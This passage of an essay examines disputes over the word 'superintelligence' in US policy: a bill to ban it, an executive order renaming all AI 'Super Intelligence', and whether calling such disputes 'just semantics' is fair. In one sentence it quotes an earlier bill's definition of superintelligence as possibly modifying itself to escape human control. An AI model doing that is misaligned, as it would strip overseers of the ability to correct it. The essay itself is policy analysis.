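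The argument is strong but not conclusive, because "automate" may not mean the same thing in both places. A model can automate some research tasks without automating the whole process of research. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, AI did about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Courts can spend years on questions like whether this is a capacity to automate "the process". The phrase "greatly accelerate" is no clearer. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Reason cites this estimate and accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling is enough.

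Without the word "superintelligence", the two sides can ask whether companies should be allowed to keep running models that already do a large part of AI research. Sanders and Casar could accept everything Reason says about which systems the bill covers and reply that those systems are the problem. The two sides would then disagree about what the government should ban. But the bill's name would still matter politically, because a voter who wants to prevent machines far smarter than people might support the title but oppose the bill's effect if it bans a program they use at work.

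Two other proposals show that a definition needs to fit its consequences. An earlier Senate bill, summarized in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, describes superintelligence as operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and possibly modifying itself to escape human control. That bill would set up a program to evaluate such systems, and a slightly too broad definition does less damage when it leads to a test instead of a prison sentence. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a shorter bill would still need its own definition.

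### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, six days after the bill's introduction, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The label therefore seems to make very little legal difference. If the order had told agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", the same statutes would cover the same systems, and an agency's spam filter would have the same legal status. If two government lawyers argued over whether the filter was really superintelligent, they could settle it by looking up the definition that applied. The order does change the words officials have to use in their paperwork.

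The label could still affect how people talk about policy. Let superintelligence₁ be what Sanders and Casar want to ban, and superintelligence₂ be what the executive order refers to, which includes every AI system. An official who says that the government should use superintelligence₂ to process tax returns isn't contradicting a senator who wants to ban superintelligence₁. Without the subscripts, the official appears to be promoting what the senator wants to make a crime. Someone who has learned the word from federal agencies could easily mistake the bill for a ban on all AI, and its supporters would have to keep explaining that it isn't.

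Chalmers says that accepted meanings influence which questions people can easily raise. A change in the meaning of "superintelligence" could have this effect. People who worry about machines far more capable than humans have used the word to separate those machines from ordinary software. If it comes to cover both, they will need another word. Speakers can always invent a new term, so this isn't vocabulary exhaustion, but a new term takes time to become familiar.

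It's hard to predict whether the name would make a spam filter sound alarming or make superintelligence sound as harmless as a spam filter. Researchers could find out by randomly giving people one of two versions of a question about regulating AI, identical except for the label. If the answers came out the same, the choice of label would matter little.

### "That's just semantics"

People who call a dispute merely verbal usually want it to stop, and stopping often favors one side. Suppose two officials disagree about what counts as torture. If the one with the narrower definition says they are only arguing about a word, and the other gives up, interrogators will carry on under the narrower definition. The same can happen with less dramatic words. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" partly to recommend that people keep control of AI without drastic policies, and a critic who objects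 to the word may be objecting to that recommendation. It would be unfair to reply that the critic has misunderstood the definition.

The diagnosis can also be condescending, because it may contradict what people say about their own argument. A caller to the radio show might insist that he was talking about a horse, not the word "athlete". Plunkett and Sundell wouldn't give up their analysis over this, because they think ordinary speakers are often wrong about how language works. That may be reasonable in linguistics, but it's riskier in politics, where it lets one side decide what the other is arguing about.

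You can test whether someone really believes a dispute is merely verbal by offering to settle it in their opponent's favor. James's companions could have tossed a coin over "go round". If OpenAI had told Microsoft in 2024 that the definition of AGI was just semantics, Microsoft could have proposed a definition that no system would meet for 50 years. If OpenAI had refused, that would have shown it cared which definition they used.

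The method of elimination also helps the person being dismissed. The officials can stop saying "torture" and ask whether interrogators may pour water over a prisoner's face until he thinks he is drowning, and whether anyone who does it should be prosecuted. An official who was comfortable denying that waterboarding is torture may find these questions harder to answer. It is also harder to describe the disagreement as one about words, because the questions don't use the contested term.

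Dropping a word can weaken an argument when the word itself affects how people respond. People who agree to discuss "pouring water over a prisoner's face" instead of "torture" give up a word for something most people already condemn, and may find that fewer listeners pay attention. It therefore makes sense to drop the word while working out what the disagreement is about, and then to argue openly about which definition people should adopt. A prisoner's lawyer would have to bring the word back anyway, because a law against torture protects the prisoner only if what happened to them counts as torture.
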